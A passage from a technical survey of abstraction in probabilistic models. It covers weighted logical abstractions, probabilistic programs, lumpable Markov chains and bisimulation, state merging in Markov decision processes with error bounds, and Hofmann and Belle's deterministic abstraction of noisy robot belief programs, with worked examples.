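
| Statement | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| *p* (translated as *a*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *q* (translated as *b*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *p* and *q* (translated as *a* and *b*) | 1/2 | 1/4 |

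All the literals match, including the negations, but their combination does not. The proof goes wrong where it multiplies the probability of an atom by the probability of a formula that doesn't mention it. This is correct only if the two are independent, but a theory can make atoms depend on each other even if they never appear in the same formula. For the proof to work, the high-level atoms must be independent of each other, and so must their translations. The 2020 journal version doesn't include this assumption in the theorem or in the definition of a separable mapping. It gives the multiplication rule only later, for theories whose parts share no atoms.

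The test can also give the wrong result in the university example. Suppose a high-level model makes a student's grade bad, ok or good with probability 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35 respectively, regardless of the course. Every literal about difficulty or grades then has the right probability, but the model gives "the course is not easy and the grade is good" a probability of 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, when the true probability is 0.

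To test for a weighted exact abstraction, Belle adds two checks of the logical match. The first requires that the low-level theory imply the translation of every statement in the high-level theory. This establishes soundness, and it would reject the example with *p* and *q* because the low-level theory doesn't imply that *a* and *b* are equivalent. The second, meant to establish completeness, requires that if a high-level literal is consistent with the high-level theory, its translation is consistent with the low-level theory.

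Reversing the roles gives a counterexample to the second check. Now *a* and *b* are equivalent at the low level, and *p* and *q* are independent at the high level, again with probability 1/2 each. The high-level theory contains no statements, so it passes the soundness check automatically. Each of the four literals is consistent at both levels and has probability 1/2, so the model also passes the other two checks. But the high-level scenario in which *p* is true and *q* is false has no low-level match, so the model is not complete. It isn't exact either, because "*p* and *q*" has probability 1/4 at the high level and 1/2 at the low level. The proof constructs a low-level assignment that agrees with the high-level scenario, but doesn't show that this assignment satisfies the low-level theory.

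If both theories split into matching parts that share no atoms, checking each part separately is a correct way to shorten the test. For example, if ten high-level atoms form five independent pairs, there are only 5 × 4 = 20 combinations to compare.

A modeller can construct some abstractions without a search. If a group of low-level atoms appears in the theory only as one fixed "or" statement, the modeller can replace that statement everywhere with a new atom. For example, if a theory about a machine mentions power cuts and blown fuses only in the phrase "there is a power cut or the fuse has blown", the modeller can replace the phrase with "no electricity" and give the new atom the weight of the old phrase. The result is a weighted exact abstraction, but the modeller can no longer use it to answer questions about the fuse.

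### Programs with random choices

A probabilistic program makes random choices, and it can describe a probability distribution too complex to write down as a table. Predicate abstraction is an older method that simplifies ordinary programs by tracking only whether chosen statements, called predicates, are true. Suppose a program adds 1 to a whole number *x*, and the abstraction records only whether *x* is negative. A number that isn't negative stays that way. A negative number usually stays negative, but −1 becomes 0, so the abstract program has to allow both outcomes when *x* is negative.

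*Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (Holtzen, Millstein and Van den Broeck, 2017) replaces such an open choice with a coin flip. Its definition of soundness requires only that the abstract program give a positive probability to whatever the original program does. Any coin that can land on either side meets this requirement, whether it keeps *x* negative 1% of the time or 99%. Like a weighted sound abstraction, the abstract program shows what is possible but may give the wrong probabilities.

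With the right coins, the probabilities can be exact. In one of their examples, a program picks a random number *a* between 0 and 10. It then picks *b* between 0 and 10 if *a* is below 5, and between 0 and 20 otherwise. It picks *c* in the same way, depending on *b*. The abstraction records only whether each number is below 5:

- *a* is below 5 with probability 1/2.
- *b* is below 5 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8.
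- *c* is below 5 with probability 3/8 × 1/2 + 5/8 × 1/4 = 11/32.

This is also the answer for the original program. The abstraction is exact because each choice depends only on whether the previous number was below 5.

*Sound Abstraction and Decomposition of Probabilistic Programs* (Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein, 2018) introduces a stricter requirement, distributional soundness. For every starting distribution, including those that put all the probability on one state, running the original program and then taking the push-forward must give the same distribution as taking the push-forward first and then running the abstract program. This requirement is in effect the step-then-abstract condition from the counter. Belle compares distributional soundness to weak exact abstraction, since both require equal probabilities but no match between logical theories.

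No coin flip can meet this requirement for the program that adds 1 to *x*. If *x* is equally likely to be any whole number from −5 to 4, four of the five negative numbers stay negative, so the coin should keep *x* negative with probability 0.8. If *x* is certain to be −1, the coin should never keep it negative. The 2018 algorithm solves the problem by adding another predicate, whether *x* starts below −1. That predicate determines whether *x* ends up negative, so the abstract program needs no coin. In the first case, the user only has to work out that *x* starts below −1 with probability 0.4.

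Abstraction can split a hard calculation into easier ones. Suppose a program multiplies *x* by *y* rounded down to a whole number. The result is 0 exactly when *x* is 0 or *y* is at least 0 and less than 1. If *x* and *y* are independent and these two events have probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the probability that the result is 0 is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, which we can calculate without considering every combination of *x* and *y*.

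Holtzen and colleagues tested three programs with a tool that calculates exact probabilities. In all three, building and using the abstraction took less time than analysing the original program. One program shuffles six cards, and the question is how likely card 1 is to end up on top. Treating the other five cards as identical reduces the number of arrangements from 720 to 6. The researchers made this abstraction by hand, because their algorithm can't produce it.

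Each program was chosen to show a particular structure that abstraction can exploit, so the results don't show how often the method would help with other programs. Someone also has to choose the predicates, and given *n* predicates, the basic algorithm may add up to 2ⁿ more. The theory excludes programs with unbounded loops, so it doesn't cover random processes that may go on forever.

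## Grouping the states of stochastic processes

The push-forward distribution gives the right probabilities for a single moment, but a high-level model of an ongoing process also has to predict the next group from the present one. The bell model failed at this. In a 1960 textbook, John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell gave the condition under which a grouping avoids this failure.

### Lumpability

A Markov chain, whose present state alone fixes the odds of the next, is lumpable for a given grouping if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group:

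*P*(*s*, *C*) = *P*(*t*, *C*) for all states *s* and *t* in the same group and every group *C*,

where *P*(*s*, *C*) adds up the probabilities of moving from *s* to each state in *C*.

For example, suppose a machine runs in states 1 and 2, which form group A, and is down in states 3 and 4, which form group B.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to A in total | to B in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
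| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

States 1 and 2 have different rows, but both lead to B with probability 0.2. States 3 and 4 both lead to A with probability 0.4. The groups therefore form a two-state Markov chain. In the long run, moves from A to B are as common as moves from B to A, so the share of time in A times 0.2 equals the share in B times 0.4. The machine therefore runs 2/3 of the time and is down 1/3 of the time.

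The two-state chain also gives the right probability for every sequence of groups. If the machine is running now, the chance that it will be running two steps later is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and knowing whether it is in state 1 or state 2 would not change that. An observer who doesn't know the exact state has to average over the possible states, but an average of equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. In the bell model the numbers were 0, 0 and 1, so the average depended on the weights.

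When every probability is 0 or 1, lumpability becomes the step-then-abstract condition from the example of the counter. Lumpability is also the condition that distributional soundness places on a program that performs one step of the chain. Some groupings that are not lumpable still behave like a Markov chain from certain starting distributions, but only a lumpable grouping does so from every starting distribution.

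### Probabilistic bisimulation

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou reached the same condition in 1991 by adding probabilities to ordinary bisimulation, which ignores how likely moves are. Their definition divides the states into classes so that, for every action, two states in the same class have the same total probability of moving into each class.

A Markov chain has no actions to choose between, so for chains this definition is the same as that of lumpability, with "class" in place of "group". We only have to add labels to the states. Without labels, a single group containing all four states is lumpable, because the machine stays in that group with probability 1, but the resulting model can't show whether the machine is running. If we label each state "running" or "down" and allow only groups whose states all have the same label, the lumpable groupings are exactly the probabilistic bisimulations.

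Bisimilar states give the same probability to every event that we can describe with the labels, such as "the machine goes down within ten steps and is running again one step later". A simulation preserves less. *On Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems*, by Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues, describes the usual choice, in which any lower bound on the probability of good behaviour in the high-level model also holds in the low-level one.

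Partition refinement finds the coarsest probabilistic bisimulation if the algorithm compares states by their total probability of stepping into each group, rather than by whether they can step into it. It splits a group whenever these probabilities differ between its states. On the machine, it stops immediately with the groups A and B.

### When the groups almost match

Suppose breakdowns become more frequent in state 2. The probability of staying in 2 falls to 0.6 and the probability of moving to 3 rises to 0.2, so the process leaves A from state 2 with probability 0.3.

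The machine's future now depends on which state in A it is in, so the past matters too. A machine that starts in state 1 goes down at the first step with probability 0.2. If it keeps running, it is in state 1 with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and in state 2 with probability 0.375. Its chance of going down at the second step is then 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.2375.

Partition refinement now separates state 1 from state 2. It must then separate state 3 from state 4, because state 3 moves to state 1 with probability 0.4 and state 4 with probability 0.1. Changing one row has removed the whole simplification, and a change of one in a million would have had the same effect. Measured probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so modellers need to know how much error they introduce by grouping states whose probabilities differ slightly.

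Suppose the modeller keeps the two-state chain and its 0.2. Its odds for the next group are now off by at most 0.1. To see how this error can build up, we can run the machine and the chain side by side with the same random numbers. While both are in A, let each of them leave if the number falls below its own chance of leaving. They then part only if the number lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and the machine is in state 2. As long as they have not parted, each new step separates them with probability at most 0.1, so they stay together for *T* steps with probability at least 0.9^*T*. The probability of any event during those steps therefore differs between the two models by at most

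1 − 0.9^*T*.

This limit is 0.10 for one step, 0.41 for five and 0.65 for ten. After 50 steps it is above 0.99, so it guarantees almost nothing. Some systems reach the limit. For example, if a fault occurs with probability 0.1 at every step and the high-level model leaves it out, the true probability of a fault within ten steps is 0.65, but the model gives 0.

The high-level model of the machine is much more accurate for questions about a single moment. In the model, the chance of running at the next step is 0.8 from A and 0.4 from B. These differ by 0.4, so an existing error in the chance of being in A shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step. The mismatch between the model and the machine adds at most 0.1 per step, so the total error never exceeds 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. In the long run, the machine runs 61.5% of the time, while the model predicts 66.7%.

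### Merging states when an agent chooses

In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each state. The action determines a reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy's value is the expected total of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The value of an action in a state is the same expected total when the agent takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards.

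Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman worked towards a unified theory of merging states in these processes in 2006. The standard criteria differ in what the merged states must have in common:

| Merged states share | Result of solving the merged model | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| the same model: equal rewards, and equal probabilities of moving into each group, for every action | the best policy, and the correct value of every policy that treats a group as one state | only details that never affect rewards or moves between groups |
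| the same action values | the best policy and its value | the odds behind the values |
| the same best action | possibly a worse policy | the values that other states need for their own choices |

States with the same model have the same action values, and states with the same action values have the same best action. Each row of the table therefore allows at least as much merging as the row above.

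To see what the second criterion loses, suppose a robot can accept an offer or take 3 instead. In state *x* the offer is a sure payment of 5, and in state *y* it is a gamble that pays 10 or nothing with equal probability. Accepting is worth 5 on average in both states, so the criterion merges them. This does no harm if the only aim is a high average payment. But the chance of getting nothing is 0 in *x* and 1/2 in *y*, and the merged model can't preserve both. If the gamble's prize later falls from 10 to 4, accepting in *y* is worth only 2 on average, so the robot should take the 3 in *y* but still accept the offer in *x*.

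The third criterion can lead to worse decisions in states outside the group. Suppose "continue" is the best action in both *x* and *y*, but its reward is 10 in *x* and 1 in *y*. In an earlier state, the robot can go to *x*, go to *y*, or take a reward of 6 immediately. If the merged model weights *x* and *y* equally, the value of the group is 5.5, so the best plan in that model is to take the 6. The better plan, going to *x* and continuing, can still be written in terms of the groups, but solving the merged model doesn't find it.

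A stricter version of the third criterion avoids this error by also requiring the best action to have the same value in all the merged states. Averaging then leaves that value unchanged and can't raise any other action's value above it.

Only the first criterion lets a modeller decide what to merge by comparing rewards and transitions. The other two require knowing the best actions or their values, which usually means solving the low-level model first. Such groupings can still help explain a policy or reuse it on a related problem.

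### How small errors affect value

The first criterion has an approximate version. Suppose that for every state and action, the high-level reward is within ε_R of the true reward, and the high-level probability of moving into any set of groups is within ε_P of the true probability. Let *V*_max be the highest possible value, and let Δ be the largest difference between the two models' values for any state.

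The gap has three sources. The immediate reward can be wrong by ε_R. At the next step, a probability of at most ε_P goes to the wrong groups, which can change the value by at most ε_P × *V*_max. The values of the groups themselves can be wrong by Δ. The last two lie one step ahead, so the discount applies to them:

Δ ≤ ε_R + γ(ε_P × *V*_max + Δ).

Moving Δ to one side gives

Δ ≤ (ε_R + γ × ε_P × *V*_max) / (1 − γ).

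If the discount is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the high-level model has correct rewards and a transition error of 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 × 100 / 0.01 = 9.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the rewards could also be wrong by 0.01, the bound would rise to 10.9.

An error of one in a thousand can make the estimated value wrong by almost that much. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step but breaks for good with probability 0.001 per step, and the high-level model ignores breakdowns. The model values the robot's future at 100, but the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91.

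A shorter horizon makes the possible gap much smaller. With a discount of 0.9, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the same transition error allows a gap of at most 0.09, less than 1% of the scale.

The bound limits how far a policy can fall short of the value the high-level model predicts for it. The loss compared with the best possible policy can be twice the bound, or 19.8 in the first example, because the high-level model may overestimate the chosen policy's value by 9.9 and underestimate the best policy's value by 9.9.

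### Carrying a policy back to the low level

A real vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, and its controller usually can't apply a high-level action directly. In *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016) deal with both problems by matching pairs of states and translating actions. Their approximate probabilistic simulation allows the outputs of matched states, such as positions, to differ by up to ε, and allows the match to fail with probability up to δ at each step.

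For every high-level action available in a matched pair, the translation must supply a low-level action. Under these two actions, it must be possible to draw the next high-level and low-level states together, each with its correct probabilities, so that they match with probability at least 1 − δ. The starting states must meet the same requirement. When both errors are zero, this is an exact probabilistic simulation.

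*Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) gives a simple example of drawing two random states jointly. The states are numbers, the first distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1, and they match if the second is the absolute value of the first. Drawing the first number and using its absolute value as the second gives the second number the right distribution and always produces a match.

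The low-level controller uses these joint draws to follow a high-level policy. It keeps a high-level state in memory. At each step it looks up the policy's action for that state, translates the action and carries it out. It then observes the system's new state and draws a new high-level state to pair with it. If the two states fail to match, a fallback controller takes over, and the rest of the run is counted as lost in the guarantee.

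The match holds throughout *N* steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^(*N*+1), where the extra 1 covers the draw of the starting states. The error grows as it did in the machine example. Suppose a robot must stay inside a corridor for 99 steps, δ is 0.0001, and the high-level policy keeps the simulated robot at least ε from the walls with probability 0.95. The match fails at some point with probability at most 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.01, so the real robot stays inside the corridor with probability at least 0.94.

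The output error can stay bounded over time. In one of Haesaert and colleagues' examples, both models move any two states closer together at each step, and their noise comes from a common source. If the two noise terms never differ by more than a fixed amount, the distance between the two models' states stays bounded, as it did between the halving system and its rounded version. The match then never fails, so δ is zero.

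When analysis doesn't yield a suitable matching, it may be possible to estimate the distance between two models by running both. In *Approximate abstractions of stochastic systems*, Abate and Prandini simplified a system with six variables to one with four and ran both 2,573 times with the same random inputs. After discarding the 186 worst runs, they could conclude that the outputs stay within 1.21 of each other for six time units with probability at least 0.9. The chance that an unlucky sample made this conclusion false is at most one in a million. In 1,000 further runs, the outputs stayed within that distance 938 times. The method needs no assumptions about the dynamics, but it covers only a finite period and does not translate a policy from one model to the other.

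### Disturbances without probabilities

Sometimes engineers know only a range for a quantity. They may know, for instance, that a vehicle's response to steering lies between 0.8 and 0.9, but have no probabilities for the values in between. Badings and Abate treat such a quantity as the choice of an opponent. In their probabilistic alternating simulation, two matched states have to pass a test with four moves:

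1. The high-level policy may choose any high-level action.
2. The controller must have a low-level action to answer it.
3. The opponent may then choose any low-level disturbance.
4. The high-level model must contain a disturbance that makes the next states match with probability 1.

The order matters because the controller has to act before it knows the disturbance. The fourth move ensures that the high-level model allows for whatever happens. For every low-level opponent there is then a high-level opponent that gives the same probability of success. The worst case therefore can't be worse at the low level than at the high level, so the translated policy succeeds with at least the probability computed for the high-level model.

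They tested this on a simulated vehicle, described by its position, heading and speed, that had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. The high-level model divided the possible states into 320,000 cells and offered 49 actions. It was an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

| What the engineers know about steering and drag | Transitions | Time to build and solve | Guaranteed chance of success |
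|---|---|---|---|
| both exactly 0.85 | 205 million | 14 minutes | 0.996 |
| each between 0.8 and 0.9 | 354 million | 24 minutes | 0.995 |

All 10,000 simulated runs in each case succeeded. The runs set both quantities to their true value of 0.85, in the middle of the range, so they don't test the worst case, which only the proof covers. When Badings and Abate widened the range to between 0.7 and 1, the high-level model became too conservative to give any useful guarantee. One reason is that the opponent can pick new values at every step, although a real vehicle's response to steering may well stay fixed. A model with fixed but unknown values would be much harder to solve.

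The matching in this work is exact, and the ranges account for the differences between states in a cell. Badings and Abate leave an error-tolerant version, like the one from 2016, to future work.

### Merging states by cause

The vehicle's grid has the same cells whatever property is being studied. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) instead groups states to suit one property, such as the chance of reaching a goal or of running out of power.

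Their main example is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger and recharge in time. A model of it has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid. Many differences between these states, including whether the passenger is on board, do not affect the risk of an empty battery.

The method first solves the full model and selects the states in which the property is especially likely or unlikely to hold. It then finds causes, which are minimal combinations of simple conditions that guarantee a state is in the selected set. Dropping any condition from a cause would let in states outside the set. In the taxi example, one cause is that the battery is not empty and the taxi is in the corner with the charging station. States that satisfy exactly the same causes go into one group.

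This criterion doesn't compare where the states can go next, so the groups need not be lumpable. Schmidt and colleagues try three ways of building a high-level model from them. Applied to the altered machine, whose states 1 and 2 go down with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, they work as follows:

- **Average.** Group A goes down with probability 0.25.
- **Interval.** The probability can be anything from 0.2 to 0.3.
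- **Game.** An opponent decides whether the machine is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability follows from that.

Averaging over merged states guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true probability. In one counterexample, the agent's maximum probability of reaching a target is 0.6. Merging two of the states and averaging lowers this to 0.5, while merging three raises it to 1, because the agent can repeat an action in the averaged model until it works.

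The interval and game models each give a worst-case and a best-case value, and the true value always lies between them. The game usually gives a narrower range because its opponent has to choose a real low-level state, while an interval can allow combinations of probabilities that no state has. Dehnert and colleagues explain that a game also keeps the agent's choices separate from the uncertainty that merging states creates. However, the game's policy is less simple, because the agent acts after the opponent has picked a state, so its action may differ between states in the same group.

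These bounds hold for any grouping that keeps target states separate from other states and merges only states with the same available actions, so they don't show that causes are a good basis for merging. Evidence for that has to come from the experiments, which compared three causal groupings on 14 benchmarks, including grid worlds and communication protocols.

Grouping by a single set of causes kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. A finer version, which repeats the search on successive slices of the state space, gave narrow bounds on 10 benchmarks and good policies on only 5. The more traditional method, deleting whole variables, usually produced the largest models. It could delete nothing in 38% of the original benchmarks, and Schmidt and colleagues left those out of the comparison. They did not compare their groups with groups produced by bisimulation or with non-causal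 groupings of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the reduction is due to the causes.

A valid bound can also be too wide to be useful. In about half the experiments, the interval model's bounds on the probability were simply 0 and 1. Averaging offers no guarantees, but it gave nearly perfect policies almost half the time and reasonable ones in about 35 of 44 experiments.

For now, the method doesn't save computation, because it must solve the full model before shrinking it, and some searches for causes had not finished after 12 hours. One possible solution is to find the causes in a small version of a problem and use them to group the states of a larger one. In tests, this also shrank the larger models to less than 20% of their original size. The resulting policies were close to optimal for several of these models but as bad as possible for some others.

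## Replacing a noisy robot program with a deterministic one

Hofmann and Belle (2023), in *Abstracting Noisy Robot Programs*, remove the probabilities from the high-level model, whereas the controllers that Haesaert, Badings and their colleagues build follow a high-level model that contains them. The robot's motors and sensors are unreliable, but in the high-level model its programmer can use a goto action that always works. The method combines two ideas from earlier sections: refinement mappings, which translate high-level actions into low-level programs in the language Golog, and Belle's matching of probabilities between two models of a single moment.

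### Acting on beliefs

A robot with unreliable motors has to act without knowing exactly where it is. Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Hector Levesque added degrees of belief to the situation calculus in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (1999). Hofmann and Belle use a later logic of the same kind.

In this logic, each initial scenario has a weight, and each action has a likelihood that may depend on the situation. The modeller also lists which actions the robot can't tell apart. For example, move(−1, 0) means the robot tries to move 1 metre closer to a wall but stays where it is. The robot knows the first number, its own command, but not the second, so it can't distinguish move(−1, 0) from move(−1, −1), in which the move succeeds.

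A state now consists of a scenario and the actions so far. Its weight is the scenario's initial weight multiplied by the likelihoods of those actions. The robot's degree of belief in a statement φ is

belief in φ = (weight of the states in which φ is true) / (weight of all the states),

where both sums cover only the states that the robot can't distinguish from the actual one. The robot knows φ if its belief in φ is 1.

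Belle and Levesque proposed programs that use these beliefs. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) describes them as Golog programs in which any action or sensor reading may be noisy and every test is about the agent's beliefs. "Move closer until you know that you are near the wall" is a simple belief program.

### The robot and the wall

In Hofmann and Belle's example, a robot starts 3 metres from a wall and knows it. It can try to move 1 metre closer or 1 metre away. It moves the intended distance with probability 0.6, and the result is off by 1 metre in either direction with probability 0.2 each. Its sonar measures the correct distance with probability 0.8 and is off by 1 metre in either direction with probability 0.1 each. (One printed axiom makes the robot jump to whatever distance the sonar measures. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level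 Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, corrects this, and the calculations below use the corrected axiom.)

Suppose the robot tries to move closer once. It is then at 1, 2 or 3 metres with probability 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the sonar now measures 2 metres, the three states have weights 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The robot's belief that it is at most 2 metres away is therefore 0.50/0.52, or about 0.96. The other readings work in the same way:

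| Sonar reading after one move | Probability of this reading | Belief that the distance is at most 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 |

The robot has an 80% chance of being within 2 metres, but only a 24% chance of knowing that it is. To know this, it needs a reading of 1 or less, because after a reading of 2 it could still be at 3 metres.

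The high-level model has three locations, near, middle and far, and the robot starts in the middle. The actions goto(near) and goto(far) are always possible, have likelihood 1, and take the robot to the place they name. The refinement mapping is as follows:

| High-level term | Low-level translation |
|---|---|
| near | at most 2 metres from the wall |
| middle | more than 2 and at most 5 metres |
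| far | more than 5 metres |
| goto(near) | take a sonar reading; until the robot knows it is near, move 1 metre closer and take another reading |
| goto(far) | take a sonar reading; until the robot knows it is far, move 1 metre away and take another reading |

The loop turns unreliable movements into a reliable action. Each movement may fail, but the program can't finish until the readings have ruled out every location that isn't near. Starting from 3 metres, goto(near) ends at the first reading of 1 or less. After that, goto(far) ends at the first reading of 7 or more.

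A run of the high-level program "go near, then go far" might look like this at the low level:

| High-level action | True distance after each move | Sonar readings |
|---|---|---|
| goto(near) | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| goto(far) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 7 |

The run has 18 low-level actions (8 moves and 10 readings) but only two high-level ones. It extends a run printed in the paper. The printed run stops too early, at a distance of 5 metres and a reading of 6, when the robot isn't far and can't yet know that it is.

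### Matching facts, beliefs and outcomes

To justify replacing the 18 actions with two, Hofmann and Belle define a bisimulation between a high-level and a low-level scenario, each with its initial weights. It is a set of pairs, each with one high-level and one low-level state, that all meet seven conditions:

1. Every high-level fluent is true in the high-level state exactly when its translation is true in the low-level state.
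2. The beliefs match. Take all the low-level partners of the high-level state and group those that the robot can't tell apart. Each group's share of the weight of all the low-level states that the robot can't distinguish from its members equals the high-level state's share of the weight at its own level.
3. The actions so far were possible at both levels.
4. If a high-level action is possible, its program has at least one complete run after which the new states also form a pair.
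5. If the program for a high-level action has a complete run, the action is possible, and the states after the action and the run form a pair.
6. Every high-level state that has a positive initial weight, and that the robot can't distinguish from the present one, has a partner among the low-level states that the robot can't distinguish from the present one.
7. The same holds with the levels reversed.

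The two scenarios match if such a set contains the pair of their initial states and no low-level state is paired with two high-level states. Without the second condition, the same low-level weight could count towards two high-level states, and the beliefs would not add up correctly.

Conditions 1, 4 and 5 come from the bisimulation for agents without probabilities. In both versions, the levels only have to match before and after each high-level action, so the robot's beliefs can change in any way while goto is running.

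An example in Hofmann's thesis illustrates condition 2. A high-level state has weight 1, and the only other state that the robot can't distinguish from it has weight 3, so the first state's share is 1/4. Its low-level partners form two groups, one with weight 0.7 out of 2.8 and the other with weight 0.5 out of 2, so each group's share is also 1/4. The total weights can differ because belief depends only on the shares.

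In the wall example, the high-level robot always knows where it is, so every share must be 1. The loop meets this requirement because it tests only what the robot knows. If the robot can't distinguish two low-level states, it knows the same things in both, so the loop ends in both or in neither. When the loop ends, the robot is near the wall in all the states it can't distinguish.

A loop that stopped at 95% confidence could not be replaced by a deterministic action. After one move and a reading of 2, the robot would stop with a belief of 0.96, although it might still be at 3 metres. That state would need a matching high-level state in which the robot isn't near, but goto(near) never leads to one. The modeller would have to put a probability of failure back into the high-level action.

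The printed definition needs a small correction for the example to satisfy it. The axioms give a 50-metre jump a likelihood of zero but don't make it impossible. Conditions 5 and 7 cover every possible action, so they include a run in which the robot tries to move closer, jumps 50 metres away, and gets a reading of 1. The robot would then "know" that it is near when it isn't, which violates condition 1. Treating actions with a likelihood of zero as impossible solves the problem.

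### A mapping that fails at the start

An earlier version of the example, in *Using Abstraction for Interpretable Robot Programs in Stochastic Domains* (Hofmann and Belle, 2022), shows how the definition can reveal a modeller's mistake. The robot also starts 3 metres from the wall, and "near" also means at most 2 metres, but the high-level theory puts the robot near the wall at the start.

A bisimulation must pair the initial states, but condition 1 rules this pair out because "near" is true at the high level and its translation is false. So no bisimulation exists, however well the goto programs work. Given the instruction "if you are not near, go near", a programmer using the high-level model would conclude that the robot can skip the move, although it is a metre too far away.

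Hofmann and Belle's slides for the same workshop contain a similar mismatch. The robot starts at 4 metres, but "near" means up to 3 metres and "far" means 5 or more. It therefore starts in neither place, although the high-level theory puts it in one of the two. The 2023 version fixes this by adding the middle location and starting the robot there.

### What carries over

Hofmann and Belle prove that, in matching states, every high-level statement about present facts or beliefs has the same truth value as its translation. They also show that the complete runs of a high-level program correspond to those of its translation. Therefore, a statement is true after every complete run of the high-level program exactly when its translation is true after every complete run of the translated low-level program.

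Soundness and completeness work as they did for agents without probabilities, with two differences. The conclusions that carry over can now be about beliefs, and the robot must know the theory that describes it. Hofmann and Belle state that the theory with goto is both sound and complete.

As a result, an ordinary planner that can't handle probabilities can work out that the robot should go near and then go far. The robot then runs the translated program, whose loops handle the noise. Someone has to write the mapping, but it then works for every program in the same domain.

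These results don't cover statements about what is true after an arbitrary sequence of low-level actions, such as "the robot never touches the wall", because such a sequence can stop in the middle of a goto. They also exclude programs that interleave actions. If the robot could pause goto(near) halfway and start goto(far), the low-level run might not correspond to any order of the two high-level actions.

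### A loop that might never end

A very unlucky robot could keep trying to move closer forever without moving. The wall example still satisfies the definition because Hofmann and Belle count only finite, complete runs. Condition 4 requires at least one such run, condition 5 covers all of them, and no condition applies to runs that never end.

Ignoring endless runs has little effect here. From 3 metres or closer, each move and reading ends goto(near) with probability at least 0.24, so the chance that the loop is still running after *n* moves is at most 0.76^*n*. This approaches zero as *n* grows, so the loop ends with probability 1.

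However, the definition doesn't require this. Suppose there is a hole in the floor 3 metres from the wall, and a robot that tries to leave this spot gets permanently stuck with probability 0.99. A stuck robot never gets a reading of 1, so goto(near) runs forever. At most 1% of runs finish, but those that do all end near the wall, and the robot knows it is there. All seven conditions still hold, with the repair described above. The high-level model gives goto(near) a likelihood of 1 even though it almost always fails.

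The belief condition compares states only after the program ends, so it doesn't detect the problem. The theorems therefore guarantee where the robot will be if goto finishes, but not that it will finish.

Banihashemi and colleagues dealt with a similar gap by requiring that the agent can always complete a high-level action, however the environment reacts. That is too strict for this robot, because an environment that made every move fail could keep goto running forever, even without a hole. *A Correctness Result for Synthesizing Plans With Loops in Stochastic Domains* (2019) describes the same difficulty in planning. An earlier algorithm reports failure whenever every possible controller has at least one run that loops forever. The paper argues that a planner for noisy domains must track how likely each run is.

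Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, defines termination less strictly, requiring only that a plan can still finish from any point it might reach. In his example, a robot chopping down a tree misses one blow in ten. It could miss forever, but it can always still succeed, so the plan counts as terminating. The original goto would meet this definition, but the version with the hole would not. Belle also proves that a plan can be correct by a belief-based definition and still not terminate in this sense. In his proof, a robot doesn't notice that it has failed to pick up a saw, and its plan never ends.

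In the wall example, the natural extra requirement is that goto ends with probability 1. A user with a deadline would need a stronger guarantee, such as a 99% chance of finishing within ten moves. Liu and Lakemeyer propose a logic for stating properties that combine time and probability, and study when a computer can decide whether a belief program has such properties.

### Time, energy and collisions

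The high-level model treats every run of goto as a single step, so it contains no information about how many moves a run takes or how much battery it uses. We can calculate from the low-level axioms that goto(near) takes 2.15 moves on average from 3 metres, with a reading after each move. About one run in 200 takes more than five moves, so a robot with only enough battery for five would occasionally run out on the way.

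The model also hides how close the robot gets to the wall:

| True distance when goto(near) ends | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| 2 metres | 9% |
| 1 metre | 68% |
| 0 metres or less | 23% |

The robot reaches the wall in almost a quarter of runs, and sometimes passes through it because no axiom makes the wall solid. It gets this far because it keeps moving until it is certain that it is near the wall. At 2 metres it is already near, but the sonar confirms this only one time in ten, so the robot usually moves closer again.

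All these runs end "near", so the high-level model is correct about everything it can express. If its vocabulary included "touching the wall", some runs of goto(near) would make that true and others false. A single deterministic action couldn't match both outcomes, so the abstraction would fail. The high-level model can be deterministic partly because the modeller left out terms for details that vary between runs.

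### When the noise model is wrong

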